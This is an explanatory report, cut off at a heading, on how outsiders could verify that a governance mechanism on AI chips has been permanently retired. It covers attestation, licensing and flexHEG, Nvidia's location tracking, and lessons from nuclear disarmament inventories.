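# Verifying to outsiders that an AI chip governance mechanism has been permanently retired

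## How an AI chip can be governed, and why its retirement is hard to prove

An AI chip governance mechanism is hardware or firmware on or around an AI chip that lets an outside authority observe, restrict or stop the chip's use. AI chips are specialised processors that data centres use to train and run AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. They are a convenient point of control because advanced AI needs many of them and few firms can make them. The United States already restricts their export to China, but smugglers have still got them there, as Nvidia's chief executive conceded to a Senate committee in December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A mechanism built into a chip would stay with it even if the chip were smuggled.

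Retirement is the permanent withdrawal of such a mechanism, as opposed to switching it off for a time. A treaty might call for it, or a vendor might promise it to win back customers. In either case, the parties with the most reason to want proof are outsiders, who did not build or run the mechanism and do not trust those who did. They could include a company that owns the chips or a foreign state, and each has its own idea of what would count as proof. The controller is the vendor, government or other body that can issue licences, rules or updates through the mechanism. Few authors have written about how a controller could prove retirement to outsiders, so much of the evidence comes from cryptography and chip inspection and, by analogy, from arms control. More evidence is available on how to govern a chip, which is where the difficulty of proving retirement begins.

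### From power-on to licence

A governed chip relies on digital signatures. The controller keeps a signing key, a secret number sk, and the manufacturer builds the matching public number pk into the chip. The controller can use sk to compute a signature s = Sign(sk, m) for any message m. The chip can use pk to check whether Verify(pk, m, s) is true, but nobody can use pk to make a new signature. The chip can therefore check that the controller approved a message without holding any of the controller's secrets.

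When the chip powers on, it runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon and that no update can change. This program and the chip's built-in keys form the root of trust, the hardware basis for secure start-up and attestation. The program loads the first piece of firmware (the low-level code that operates the device), checks its signature against pk, and passes control to it only if the check succeeds. Each piece of firmware then checks the next in the same way. This procedure is called secure boot. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Part II* of a three-part study of chip governance that an owner can easily modify or replace ordinary software, but a device with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Many devices add rollback protection, in which the chip stores a version number in secure memory and rejects any firmware whose number is too low.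 This prevents an owner from returning to an older, less restrictive release, but the controller can still sign a later version that restores whatever an earlier one removed.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own identity and the software it is running. As each piece of firmware loads, the chip computes its hash, a short value that changes if any bit of the code changes. A remote verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old response. The chip signs that number together with the hashes, using a private key unique to that device, and sends the result back. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer and compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

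Offline licensing is about the simplest control that these parts can support. Petrie and Aarne briefly describe modified firmware, possibly on chips already in service, that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator for the chip to keep working. In outline, the chip would hold an allowance of hours or of computation and count it down. Before it ran out, the owner would send the controller the chip's identity and a serial number, and the controller would sign a licence containing both, along with a new allowance. The chip would check the signature, top up the allowance and raise the serial number so that the same licence could not work twice. The owner can carry the licence to the chip as an ordinary file, so the chip needs no network connection. If the controller stops issuing licences, the chip will stop working when its allowance runs out.

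Petrie and Aarne see a use for this beyond export control. A regulator could make each new licence conditional on evidence that the owner had kept to agreed rules, which would let the timer also enforce promises about future use. They warn that physical attacks can defeat secure boot, and that auditors may find it harder to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated processor.

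### The flexHEG design

The dedicated processor is central to their main proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which they wrote for ARIA, a British government research funder. This guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip and open to audit. It monitors what the chip does and applies rules to it. A tamper-protecting casing, called the secure enclosure, surrounds both and stops anyone from interfering with the connection between them. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour for robust guarantees, all data going in and out of the AI chip passes directly through the guarantee processor. It could do this, for instance, by replacing the network interface controller, the component that connects the chip to the others in its cluster. The rules then hold without anyone having to trust the AI chip's inner workings. One rule they work through in detail is a count of the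 arithmetic operations in a training run spread over many chips.

If the enclosure is only needed to verify what owners have done, it is enough that tampering leaves traces, so that nobody could interfere with a large number of devices unnoticed. If owners are to bind themselves for the future, the enclosure must also permanently disable the AI chip when attacked, before the attacker can get at the keys or bypass the rules. This second kind of enclosure makes a later retirement harder to confirm, because an inspector who opens a working one to check whether the mechanism is still inside destroys the chip.

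The "flexible" in flexHEG means that the device's rules can be changed. A flexHEG device would accept an update if and only if enough of a pre-specified set of stakeholders had authorised it. Different kinds of update could need different approvers, and an update could change the conditions for accepting later ones. In principle, the stakeholders could therefore retire the mechanism by approving a final update that deletes every rule and blocks all further changes. But an outsider would have to believe that a device designed to accept updates had lost the ability to do so.

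Petrie and Aarne compare several ways of deploying a guarantee processor. Designing it into the chip itself gives the best security, but they estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace ungoverned ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts serious work. Changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and the older generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use. A separate part fitted to existing chips would arrive sooner but would be easier for an attacker to detach. They add that deep integration makes a mechanism harder to disable and also harder for outside auditors to examine. Retirement is easier to verify with a separate part, because inspectors can watch a technician unscrew it, whereas a processor built into the silicon can't be physically removed from a finished chip.

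Rival states might not trust the design even while it is in service. In *Part III* of the study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss the fear that even an open design could contain subtle weaknesses that reviewers miss. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, and they think such flaws could be even harder to find in physical defences, where the science is less settled than in cryptography. They propose joint design work, in which the partners justify every choice to each other, and doubled hardware, in which a device uses one processor from each bloc and locks unless the two agree. They rule out letting one bloc build the guarantee processor for the other's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could let the builder restrict those chips in unexpected ways. The same doubts apply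 to retirement, since a state that could not rule out a hidden function while the mechanism was running has no better grounds for ruling one out after the controller says the mechanism is gone.

### The circularity

Suppose the controller does say so, and an outsider asks for proof. The obvious step is to ask the chip, through attestation, what it is now running. The trouble with this follows directly from how attestation works, and a line of probability makes it plain. Evidence shifts an outsider's opinion only so far as it is likelier under one hypothesis than under the other:

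odds after = odds before × P(evidence | retired) ÷ P(evidence | hidden control)

In the first case, the keys and the attestation code are still in place, and the chip returns a valid signed report that the mechanism is off. This result is expected whether the retirement was genuine or the controller kept a concealed control, because anyone who can design a hidden control into the chip can also make the measuring code skip it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the report barely changes the odds that the retirement was genuine.

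Now suppose the controller destroys the keys and removes the code, so the chip can no longer sign anything. A retired chip won't answer a verifier's query, but neither will a faulty chip or one with a hidden control designed to ignore queries, so the ratio is again close to one.

Another problem with the signed report is that it shows the chip still holds a working device key and root of trust. A signed update that could bring the mechanism back would usually rely on such a root of trust. If retirement means removing the whole apparatus, a valid report is evidence that the chip has not been retired. A report signed in the last minute before the keys are destroyed avoids this objection, but it covers only that minute and depends on the same code.

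Attestation can still help here. The controller could publish the source code of firmware that contains no licence check. An outsider could compile it, compute the hash, and compare that with the hash the chip reports. Chips that missed the update, because a data centre never installed it or somebody forgot a batch, would report a different hash. The ratio is then far from one, because the rival hypothesis is a mistake rather than a deception. Owners may also want to keep secure boot to protect against hackers, in which case the root of trust stays by agreement and the claim to be proved is narrower.

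Attestation is limited as proof of retirement because engineers designed it to let a remote party rely on a machine that someone else holds, with both parties trusting the manufacturer. At retirement, the party that needs convincing holds the chip and suspects the manufacturer.

### The H20 dispute

A similar dispute has already occurred over a chip with no acknowledged governance mechanism. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over concerns about built-in tracking and remote shutdown in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Nvidia answered that its chips have no kill switches.

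The public evidence was thin, and none of it was a test of a chip. The accusation relied on unnamed American specialists. A passage quoted by a reader under Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) says "US AI experts" revealed that Nvidia's chips can be located and turned off remotely. Nvidia's defense was an August 2025 blog post in which its chief security officer called backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). That explains why a sensible company would not build a kill switch, but it doesn't show that Nvidia's chips lack one.

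One reader of the Schneier blog asked how a remote shutdown could work, given that a GPU sits inside a computer, does not handle networking and so cannot receive a command. This is a fair objection to a literal off switch, but not to a licence that expires by itself. The same reader then described another control that would need no command: a chip that shuts down when it encounters certain data on a machine with a Chinese network address. He thought it would be very easy to get round. Still, within a few sentences he had gone from treating a shutdown as impossible to describing a clumsy but possible one, and a state with more at stake will take that reasoning further.

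The suspicion also had some basis. Earlier in 2025, Reuters had reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, was planning a bill to require both the tracking of exported chips and a way of stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. Chinese officials could therefore read in the press that an American lawmaker wanted such a control, though this doesn't suggest that the H20 contained one.

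Nvidia's statements about whether it can locate its chips show how little an outsider can rely on a vendor's word. Former congressional staff members told Semafor that the company had said in 2025 that it could not meet a location requirement, that doing so would take entirely new technology, and that the result would be easy to spoof; Freedom Bunker relays their account. Foster, by contrast, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's people had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Both accounts are second-hand and come from people with a side in the argument. Even so, if lawmakers in the company's own country came away with opposite ideas of what its chips can do, a foreign regulator is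 unlikely to accept a denial as conclusive. A denial carries some weight, since a company caught lying about this would be badly damaged, but a vendor would publish much the same denial whether or not its chips had a hidden switch.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Location checking exists and is spreading. Nvidia does it with Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service it opened to general use in May 2026. According to NVIDIA (2026), the owner installs a small program, called an agent, on the servers that hold the GPUs, and the agent streams data on power, temperature, faults and configuration to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can audit it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the agent only reads data, and cryptographic attestation is available on the two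 most recent chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper.

The location estimate comes from timing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the delay in a chip's exchanges with Nvidia's servers revealed which country it was in, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives t seconds after the request, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A ten-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre. Someone trying to cheat can add delay to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. The check depends on the root of trust, because proving that the reply came from the chip requires a signature from a key that only the chip holds.

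Attestation in Fleet Intelligence is a working example of this circularity. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* reports that the service validates a GPU's firmware with Nvidia's own root certificates, Nvidia's remote attestation service, and manifests that list the expected fingerprint for each firmware version. This is a sensible design for a customer worried about thieves or careless staff, but a customer worried about Nvidia would have to rely on Nvidia at every step. An owner could delete the Fleet Intelligence agent and see that it was gone, but the underlying attestation hardware would remain.

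Nvidia quickly went from offering Fleet Intelligence to requiring it for some cloud providers. Exame, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company made the tool a condition for new cloud partners in South-East Asia in early November 2026. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. It put coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TecnoAndroid notes that the company gave no timetable and did not say how the audits would establish location, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties for providers who fail to comply. Nvidia says that its GPUs have no remote off switch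 or built-in physical tracker, and that the service depends on software the customer installs.

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate had written it into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that the Republican and Democratic leaders in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the final text. Congress was still considering the Act at the time of the Senate hearing on 3 December.

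The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a congressional proposal under which chipmakers would have to keep track of where their most advanced chips are, and tell the government about any that they suspected had reached prohibited users. The American chip industry's trade body called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the requirements, replies that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

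The bill would reveal where a diverted chip was but would not allow anyone to disable it, according to Infobae's account of the Foster interview. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of a draft of the bill by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches, barred features that could disable a chip without due process, and left more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, to a later study. The prohibition may reassure foreign buyers more than the plan to study these measures does.

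Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose a stricter law requiring each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This would revive the half of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act leaves out, and it is essentially the licensing scheme that Petrie and Aarne outlined. The law is so far only planned, and flexHEG is also still a proposal.

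None of these cases is a precedent for retirement. Nvidia is extending Fleet Intelligence, and neither flexHEG nor the operating licence is in use yet. These cases don't show whether anyone has retired another control on an AI chip in front of foreign inspectors.

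## What exactly has to be shown, and to whom

In a hypothetical case, a company in state A designed 100,000 AI chips, and firms in state B own them and run them in twelve data centres. Under a licence-and-update mechanism, each chip stops working unless it gets a new licence every 90 days, and it accepts any firmware that carries the right signature. The government of A holds the signing keys and has promised to retire the mechanism permanently.

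A could keep part of this promise and break the rest. It might free 99,000 chips and overlook the others, or remove the licence check everywhere and hold on to the keys that could restore it. An outsider therefore has five claims to test:

1. Coverage: A's list includes every chip that has the mechanism.
2. Function: the mechanism no longer operates on any of them.
3. Authority: nobody can still issue a licence, rule or update that the chips would obey.
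4. No second path: no undisclosed feature can do the same job.
5. Return: bringing the mechanism back would be slow, costly or visible.

### Why the claims need separate tests

Coverage can fail in either country. If A leaves one per cent of the chips off its list, it still controls 1,000 of them. Chips can also go missing in B. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government could deliberately lose track of some chips, with a plausible excuse, and use them outside an agreement. They suggest refusing operating licences to the missing chips, which would then shut down. Retirement removes that option, so anyone worried about missing chips has to have the chips accounted for before the licences end.

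Function and authority are separate claims, because a licence timer can stop a chip even when nobody can command the mechanism. If A destroyed its keys and left the timers running, all 100,000 chips would halt within 90 days and nobody could revive them. The flexHEG design carries a similar risk. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each firmware update should expire after a set time, such as three months, and a device with no newer update to install would lock down or fall back on more restrictive rules. A therefore has to remove the licence check before it gives up the keys, and it could still restore the check until the keys are gone.

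Several parties may also share authority over updates. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) mentions a quorum of states as one option for flexHEG devices. If any k of n key-holders can approve an update, at least n − k + 1 of them must lose their keys before updates become impossible. With five holders and a quorum of three, for example, the remaining three can still approve updates after two keys are destroyed.

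The claim that there is no second path is necessary because engineers have proposed many ways to control a chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) lists kill switches, firmware licensing, hardware isolation and monitoring taps on the links between chips, and proposes another control that slows a chip without stopping it. A chip could contain several of these, and A might retire only the one it had announced. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that would be especially hard to verify as retired. It spreads thousands of redundant security blocks through the chip so that an attacker cannot bypass them all. An inspector who confirmed that a hundred of these blocks were dead would have learned little about the rest. According to the paper, third parties could trust such a system only after a detailed investigation of its design, manufacture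 and key installation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division for treaties on the use of AI chips, between checking that declared uses are as claimed and checking that no undeclared uses exist. For retirement, inspectors can test function by examining the chips on A's list. Coverage and the absence of a second path both require evidence that something does not exist, and examining the declared chips and mechanism cannot supply all of that evidence.

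An outsider will usually be less confident in the whole promise than in each of its parts. If they are 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims, they can be between 75 and 95 per cent sure that all five are true, depending on how the doubts overlap. If the doubts are independent, the figure is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Confidence in the whole also cannot exceed confidence in the weakest claim. If the outsider is 99 per cent sure of four claims but only 60 per cent sure that there is no second path, they can be at most 60 per cent sure of the retirement, and further work on the other four claims would barely raise that figure.

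### Permanence as a matter of cost

The claim about return needs a measure, because "permanent" has no technical meaning here. Arms control has the same problem. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction", since a state that has built nuclear weapons once can build them again, and more easily the second time. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, accept this but, more usefully, treat irreversibility as a scale of cost and difficulty. The scale runs from dismantling only the warheads, near the bottom, to losing every means of making new ones, near the top. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, describe a later version from an international partnership on disarmament verification.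 It measures a step's irreversibility by the cost, difficulty and time of undoing it and the likelihood that others would notice.

Applied to chips, this means estimating how much money, time and access it would take to bring a retired mechanism back, and how visible the work would be. Access matters more than in the nuclear case because a state that wants to rearm works in its own buildings, whereas A would have to restore its mechanism on chips in someone else's. The objection that knowledge survives is also weaker for chips. A's engineers will remember how to build a licence mechanism and could put one in next year's product, but that wouldn't restore it on the 100,000 chips B already has.

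The weakest form of retirement is an "allow all" policy, where the mechanism stays in place but A issues a rule that permits everything. Reversal takes only one signature and could be very fast. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on what such devices should do, asks for rules that can change about every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. On chips built to that requirement, B's data centres could go from unrestricted to locked in about ten minutes.

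A can strengthen this grade without changing the hardware. Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain future policies. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which the rules can only become more permissive. They note that the simplest version lets owners decline any update they dislike, but then nobody can force owners to fix a security flaw. A ratchet would make "allow all" nominally permanent, but the chip's own firmware enforces it, so an outsider who distrusts A's firmware faces the same circularity as with attestation.

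Removing the licence check from the firmware is stronger. To restore it, A would have to write and sign a new release and get somebody in B to install it. The owners could refuse, but they will want updates that fix faults, and A could put the check in one of those. The reversal might take weeks, and how visible it is depends on whether the owners can read the code they install.

Disconnecting the hardware adds much more work to restoring the mechanism, because somebody then has to handle every chip. Suppose the mechanism is a separate part, a technician has cut its link to the processor, and repairing the link takes half an hour. Repairing all 100,000 links would take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for 25 people, inside twelve data centres whose owners object. A could not do this secretly. If the mechanism is part of the silicon, the nearest equivalent is to blow a fuse inside the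 chip, which is harder for an outsider to see.

Destroying hardware is at the top of the scale. This means destroying the governing circuits or, if they can't be separated from the rest of the chip, the whole chip. To govern B's chips again, A would have to design new governed chips and persuade B to buy them. That would take years, going by Petrie and Aarne's estimate for governed chips, and B would notice long before A finished.

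The order of these grades is not fixed, because the quality of the work matters as much as the grade, as Cliff and colleagues point out for nuclear facilities. Elimination is normally better than conversion to another use, but disablement can be as good as elimination if it leaves a plant that would be easier to replace than to repair. Disablement can also be far worse. The steps taken at North Korea's Yongbyon site aimed to delay a restart by only about a year.

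The nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn proposed a way to disable nuclear warheads by filling their cores with wire. Many warheads have a hollow metal core with a narrow tube leading into it. A technician would push steel wire through the tube until the core was so full that it could no longer be compressed enough to explode. To undo this, the owner would have to take the warhead apart, cut the core open and remake it. An inspector could confirm that the wire was there with a gamma-ray image of one square inch. Bunn thought thousands of warheads could be treated in a few weeks, though he wanted further tests of whether someone could pull the wire back out. A chip equivalent would be a small change that is quick to make, easy to see and hard to undo.

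Cliff and colleagues argue for treating irreversibility and verifiability separately, because inspection can detect a reversal and may deter it but cannot prevent it. The study by Mayhew and colleagues rates nine disarmament steps on both how hard they would be to undo and how hard they would be to check, according to VCDNP, the Vienna research centre that published it. The grades of retirement need both ratings too. An owner can check an "allow all" policy in an afternoon by running whatever the old rules forbade, but A can undo it just as quickly. Destroying a circuit deep in the silicon is close to irreversible, but an outsider may have no practical way to confirm it.

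### Three outsiders with different fears

A firm in B that owns some of the chips fears that A has kept a way to interfere with its business. Dalrymple treats protection against this as a design requirement even while a mechanism is in service: the authority may limit what the hardware runs, but only under published policies, and it must have no secret way to shut an owner down. Malicious actors could also manipulate a remote-disable feature, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns, and anyone who stole A's keys could use one that A forgot to remove.

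The government of B has the same fear on behalf of its whole industry, but at that scale the risk is different. If each of B's 100,000 chips had an independent one per cent chance of failing, B would expect to lose about 1,000 of them, spread over twelve data centres, and would replace them. A one per cent chance that A kept a hidden master switch has the same expected loss, but it is a small chance of losing all 100,000 at once, probably in the middle of a crisis with A. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the main objection to remote disablement is political rather than technical, because it creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would reject. B's government might therefore need stronger proof than a firm would that the mechanism has been retired.

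The other outsider is state C, a rival of B that accepted limits on its own chips in return for the limits on B's. Both sets of limits are due to end on the same day. C accepts that B's chips will be free after that day, but fears that A released them early and gave B a head start.

Aarne and Petrie have a simple model of when a state would gain by being first to break such an agreement. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and that of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Neither side gains by breaking it as long as

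W × (1 − d) × p < 1

where W is the value of winning an AI race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins. With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds if p is below about 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to about 0.56. Several months of secret, unrestricted training could raise p past either figure. The authors admit that it is unrealistic to count defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe, and the numbers are only illustrative. Still, the model shows why C cares so much about dates. Proof that the mechanism is gone today doesn't tell C whether it went last night or last spring.

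An early release would be easy to hide, because A could sign an unlimited licence for a single data centre and tell nobody. Aarne and Petrie worry that some states could similarly agree in public to stricter firmware while secretly extending the old version for their own use. As one remedy, they suggest keeping each signing key inside a device that numbers every approval in sequence and blocks conflicting ones, though they leave the details to further research.

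The table shows how differently the three might judge the same evidence in the example.

| Evidence | Owner in B | Government of B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep running for months after their last licence expires | Largely satisfied: its work continues | Not satisfied: A could be saving a hidden switch for a crisis | Not satisfied: the result gives no release date |
| Inspectors watch A destroy its signing keys | Satisfied, if the licence check has already gone | Doubtful: A may have copies or a second path | Not satisfied: A may have signed early releases beforehand |
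| Tamper-evident records show every chip under limits until the agreed day | Of no use: the records stop before retirement | Of no use, for the same reason | Satisfied, if it trusts the records and the count |
| Inspectors watch the destruction of all 100,000 chips | Not satisfied: it has lost what it wanted to keep | Free of the lever, but also of the chips | Satisfied about future use, but not about earlier use |

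Who gets to look also matters. Mayhew and colleagues contrast two states that closed nuclear sites. France invited a mission from the International Atomic Energy Agency to its former Pacific test centre and showed its dismantled fissile-material plants to diplomats, independent experts and journalists. North Korea announced in 2018 that it had destroyed its Punggye-ri test site, but it admitted only journalists and no technical observers, and is now suspected of rebuilding the site. If A showed its work only to reporters, or only to the chip owners, state C would have little reason to accept the result.

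The outsiders may disagree about how permanent the retirement should be. The owners and the government of B want it to be as hard to reverse as they can get. C might prefer that it be easy to reverse, so that the limits could return if B cheated, and A might too. In nuclear disarmament, strong measures make the process harder to undo, but states are more willing to sign agreements that leave them a way out, such as a withdrawal clause. Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams, whose work Mayhew and colleagues discuss, call this the "irreversibility paradox". B could therefore lose the agreement by demanding that hardware be destroyed, while a policy set to "allow all" might be easy to agree on but give B almost nothing. Before A changes anything on the chips, the parties would have to negotiate how permanent the retirement will be and what evidence of it each will accept.

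## Counting the chips and choosing which to inspect

Inspectors cannot test a chip they don't know about, so the outsiders have to check A's list of chips before they check the chips themselves. One model is the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles. Chips are much easier to lose than missiles, however, and private firms will have bought, moved and thrown away many of them before anyone asks for a list.

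### Building the list

In the example of 100,000 chips, no single party knows where all of them are. The factory knows how many it made, the vendor knows where it shipped them, and the data centres know what they installed. Comparing these records requires an identifier that appears in all of them. A serial number printed on the chip's package is easy to read but also easy to copy. A device identity is harder to fake, because the chip proves it through attestation, using its private key. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location. Inspectors should therefore record both identifiers before retirement, because a retired chip may have no key left to sign with.

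Scher and Thiergart describe two places to start a count. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, or they could monitor the factories and follow each chip from there. Using both lets them draw up a balance:

chips made = in service + in storage + scrapped + missing

Suppose the factory packaged 103,000 chips. The vendor kept 1,800 and shipped 101,200 to B, where the data centres now have 100,000 and report that they scrapped 900. The other 300 are unaccounted for. They could be in a forgotten warehouse or have been smuggled, or a clerk may have mistyped a number. Comparing the serial numbers in the records narrows this down. If the vendor shipped a chip that no data centre has, its serial number can be traced to a particular buyer. If the same serial number appears in two data centres, there is an error or a copied label.

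The factory's own figure is also open to doubt. Some chips on each silicon wafer don't work, and the factory may not have counted these rejects carefully because they are worthless. If, for example, it made 120,000 chips, 60 on each of 2,000 wafers, and rejected 17,000, somebody could have set aside 1,200 working chips and hidden the loss by reporting a yield (the share of chips that work) one percentage point too low.

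Cross-checks are most convincing when the people who keep the records have opposite interests. An owner in B wants all its chips freed, so it will complain if A leaves any off the list. This reassures State C less, because A and B might both want to keep some chips out of the count. The vendor's own checks have a similar weakness. CBS News reports that Nvidia now plans to visit customers after delivery to make sure that chips stay where they are authorised to be. These visits would produce a useful record for the American government, but a foreign state would have to rely on the vendor for it.

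Resale, smuggling and scrapping all make the list less accurate. A resold chip stays listed under the wrong owner until someone reports the sale. Both the seller and the buyer of a smuggled chip have reason not to report it. Scrapping is the easiest excuse for a missing chip, because an owner who has hidden it can say it was shredded years ago. Unless inspectors saw the destruction or can examine identifiable remains, they should count the chip as missing.

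Retirement could also remove the limits on a missing chip. If A publishes the firmware that removes the licence check, whoever has the chip can install it. This matters little to an owner in B but a great deal to C.

### The South African inventory

South Africa is the closest precedent for checking a list of this kind. It secretly built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, took them apart in 1990 and 1991, and then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then had to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete.

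In September 1992 the IAEA reported in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* that it had found "no evidence" of anything missing. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. The inspectors had been right about the material, because South Africa had melted down the uranium from the weapons and included it in the declared stock. The treaty did not require it to say what the uranium had been for. The inspectors had also visited the desert site where South Africa had dug shafts for a nuclear test. They saw a corrugated metal building there, which the air force said it used as a store and workshop. Stumpf (1995), the head of the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, later explained that South Africa had put up an iron shed over one of the shafts in 1987.

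A list can therefore answer the question fully and still leave out what the outsider most wants to know. If B asks A for every chip with the licence mechanism, A can answer honestly without mentioning chips that have only some other control.

After the announcement, the inspectors could check the weapons programme itself. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how they interviewed the main staff, visited the sites and compared several sets of records. Each finished weapon had a log of its parts. The inspectors compared these logs with handwritten lists of the parts that technicians had later removed, and then with the identification numbers on the surviving parts, and found that the numbers matched. The team's leader, Demetrius Perricos, recalls spending about four days in a vault surrounded by these papers in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews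 published by PNNL, an American government laboratory.

The uranium was harder to check. Weapons need uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, which an enrichment plant concentrates but does not create. The amounts should therefore balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

The uranium accounts did not balance at the pilot plant that had made South Africa's weapons material. South Africa could have hidden some highly enriched uranium, or the gap could have come from poor measurement of the waste. According to Stumpf, the waste filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did, but the plant had never measured it accurately because it was worth so little. If the waste held, say, five times as much uranium-235 as the weapons-grade product, a 2 per cent error in measuring the waste would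 equal a tenth of the uranium-235 in that product. Inaccurate counts of a chip factory's rejects could hide missing chips in the same way.

The inspectors therefore used thousands of daily operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced over its lifetime. The result agreed with the declaration, and the records also explained much of the gap. A similar gap at a second plant took longer to resolve. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos report in *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica* that the accounts there relied on inaccurate nominal values for the waste, while the operating records showed much more uranium-235 going into it. Samples from the stored waste confirmed the operating records.

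This work was only possible because South Africa had kept about 15 years of records when the rules required five. To check for forgeries, the inspectors took samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the ink and paper and confirmed that the documents were as old as they appeared. One inspector told PNNL that he had never doubted the records, because after a while he could recognise the habits of the people who filled them in.

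Some things stayed uncertain. South Africa had no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in its experimental devices, or of how it had dismantled its first one. It withheld shipping documents to protect its foreign suppliers, and it had destroyed most of the classified papers in the week before de Klerk's speech. Kelley, who inspected the programme as the agency's weapons engineer, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that work to identify the contents of some waste continued until 2012. He describes the South Africans as highly cooperative, yet the agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was accounted for. An uncooperative controller could make the same job take much longer, or make it impossible.

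Kelley's first lesson is not to destroy evidence before anyone can analyse it properly. A should therefore keep its production and shipping records until the outsiders have checked them, even if it is eager to show that it is clearing everything away. But some records could help to restore what they describe. Perricos's team dealt with this by checking the bomb records and then burning them. For chips, the parties could keep the list of serial numbers, which is harmless, and destroy any stored secret keys once the inspectors no longer need them to identify the chips.

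### What a sample from the list cannot find

The IAEA's inspectors came to distinguish correctness from completeness. A declaration is correct if the items on it are as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by picking serial numbers from A's list and finding those chips. This reveals very little about completeness, because inspectors could test every chip on the list without finding any that A left off.

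To look for chips missing from the list, outsiders have to pick chips from the racks and check whether each one is listed. This only works in buildings they know about and can enter, so for chips hidden elsewhere they have to rely on indirect evidence such as the factory balance. Baker and colleagues also suggest staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but they caution that the effectiveness of these methods is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the hidden chips and how loyal those people are. Outsiders therefore have to judge whether the list is complete from several imperfect sources, and can't calculate their confidence as they can for a random sample.

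### How many chips to test

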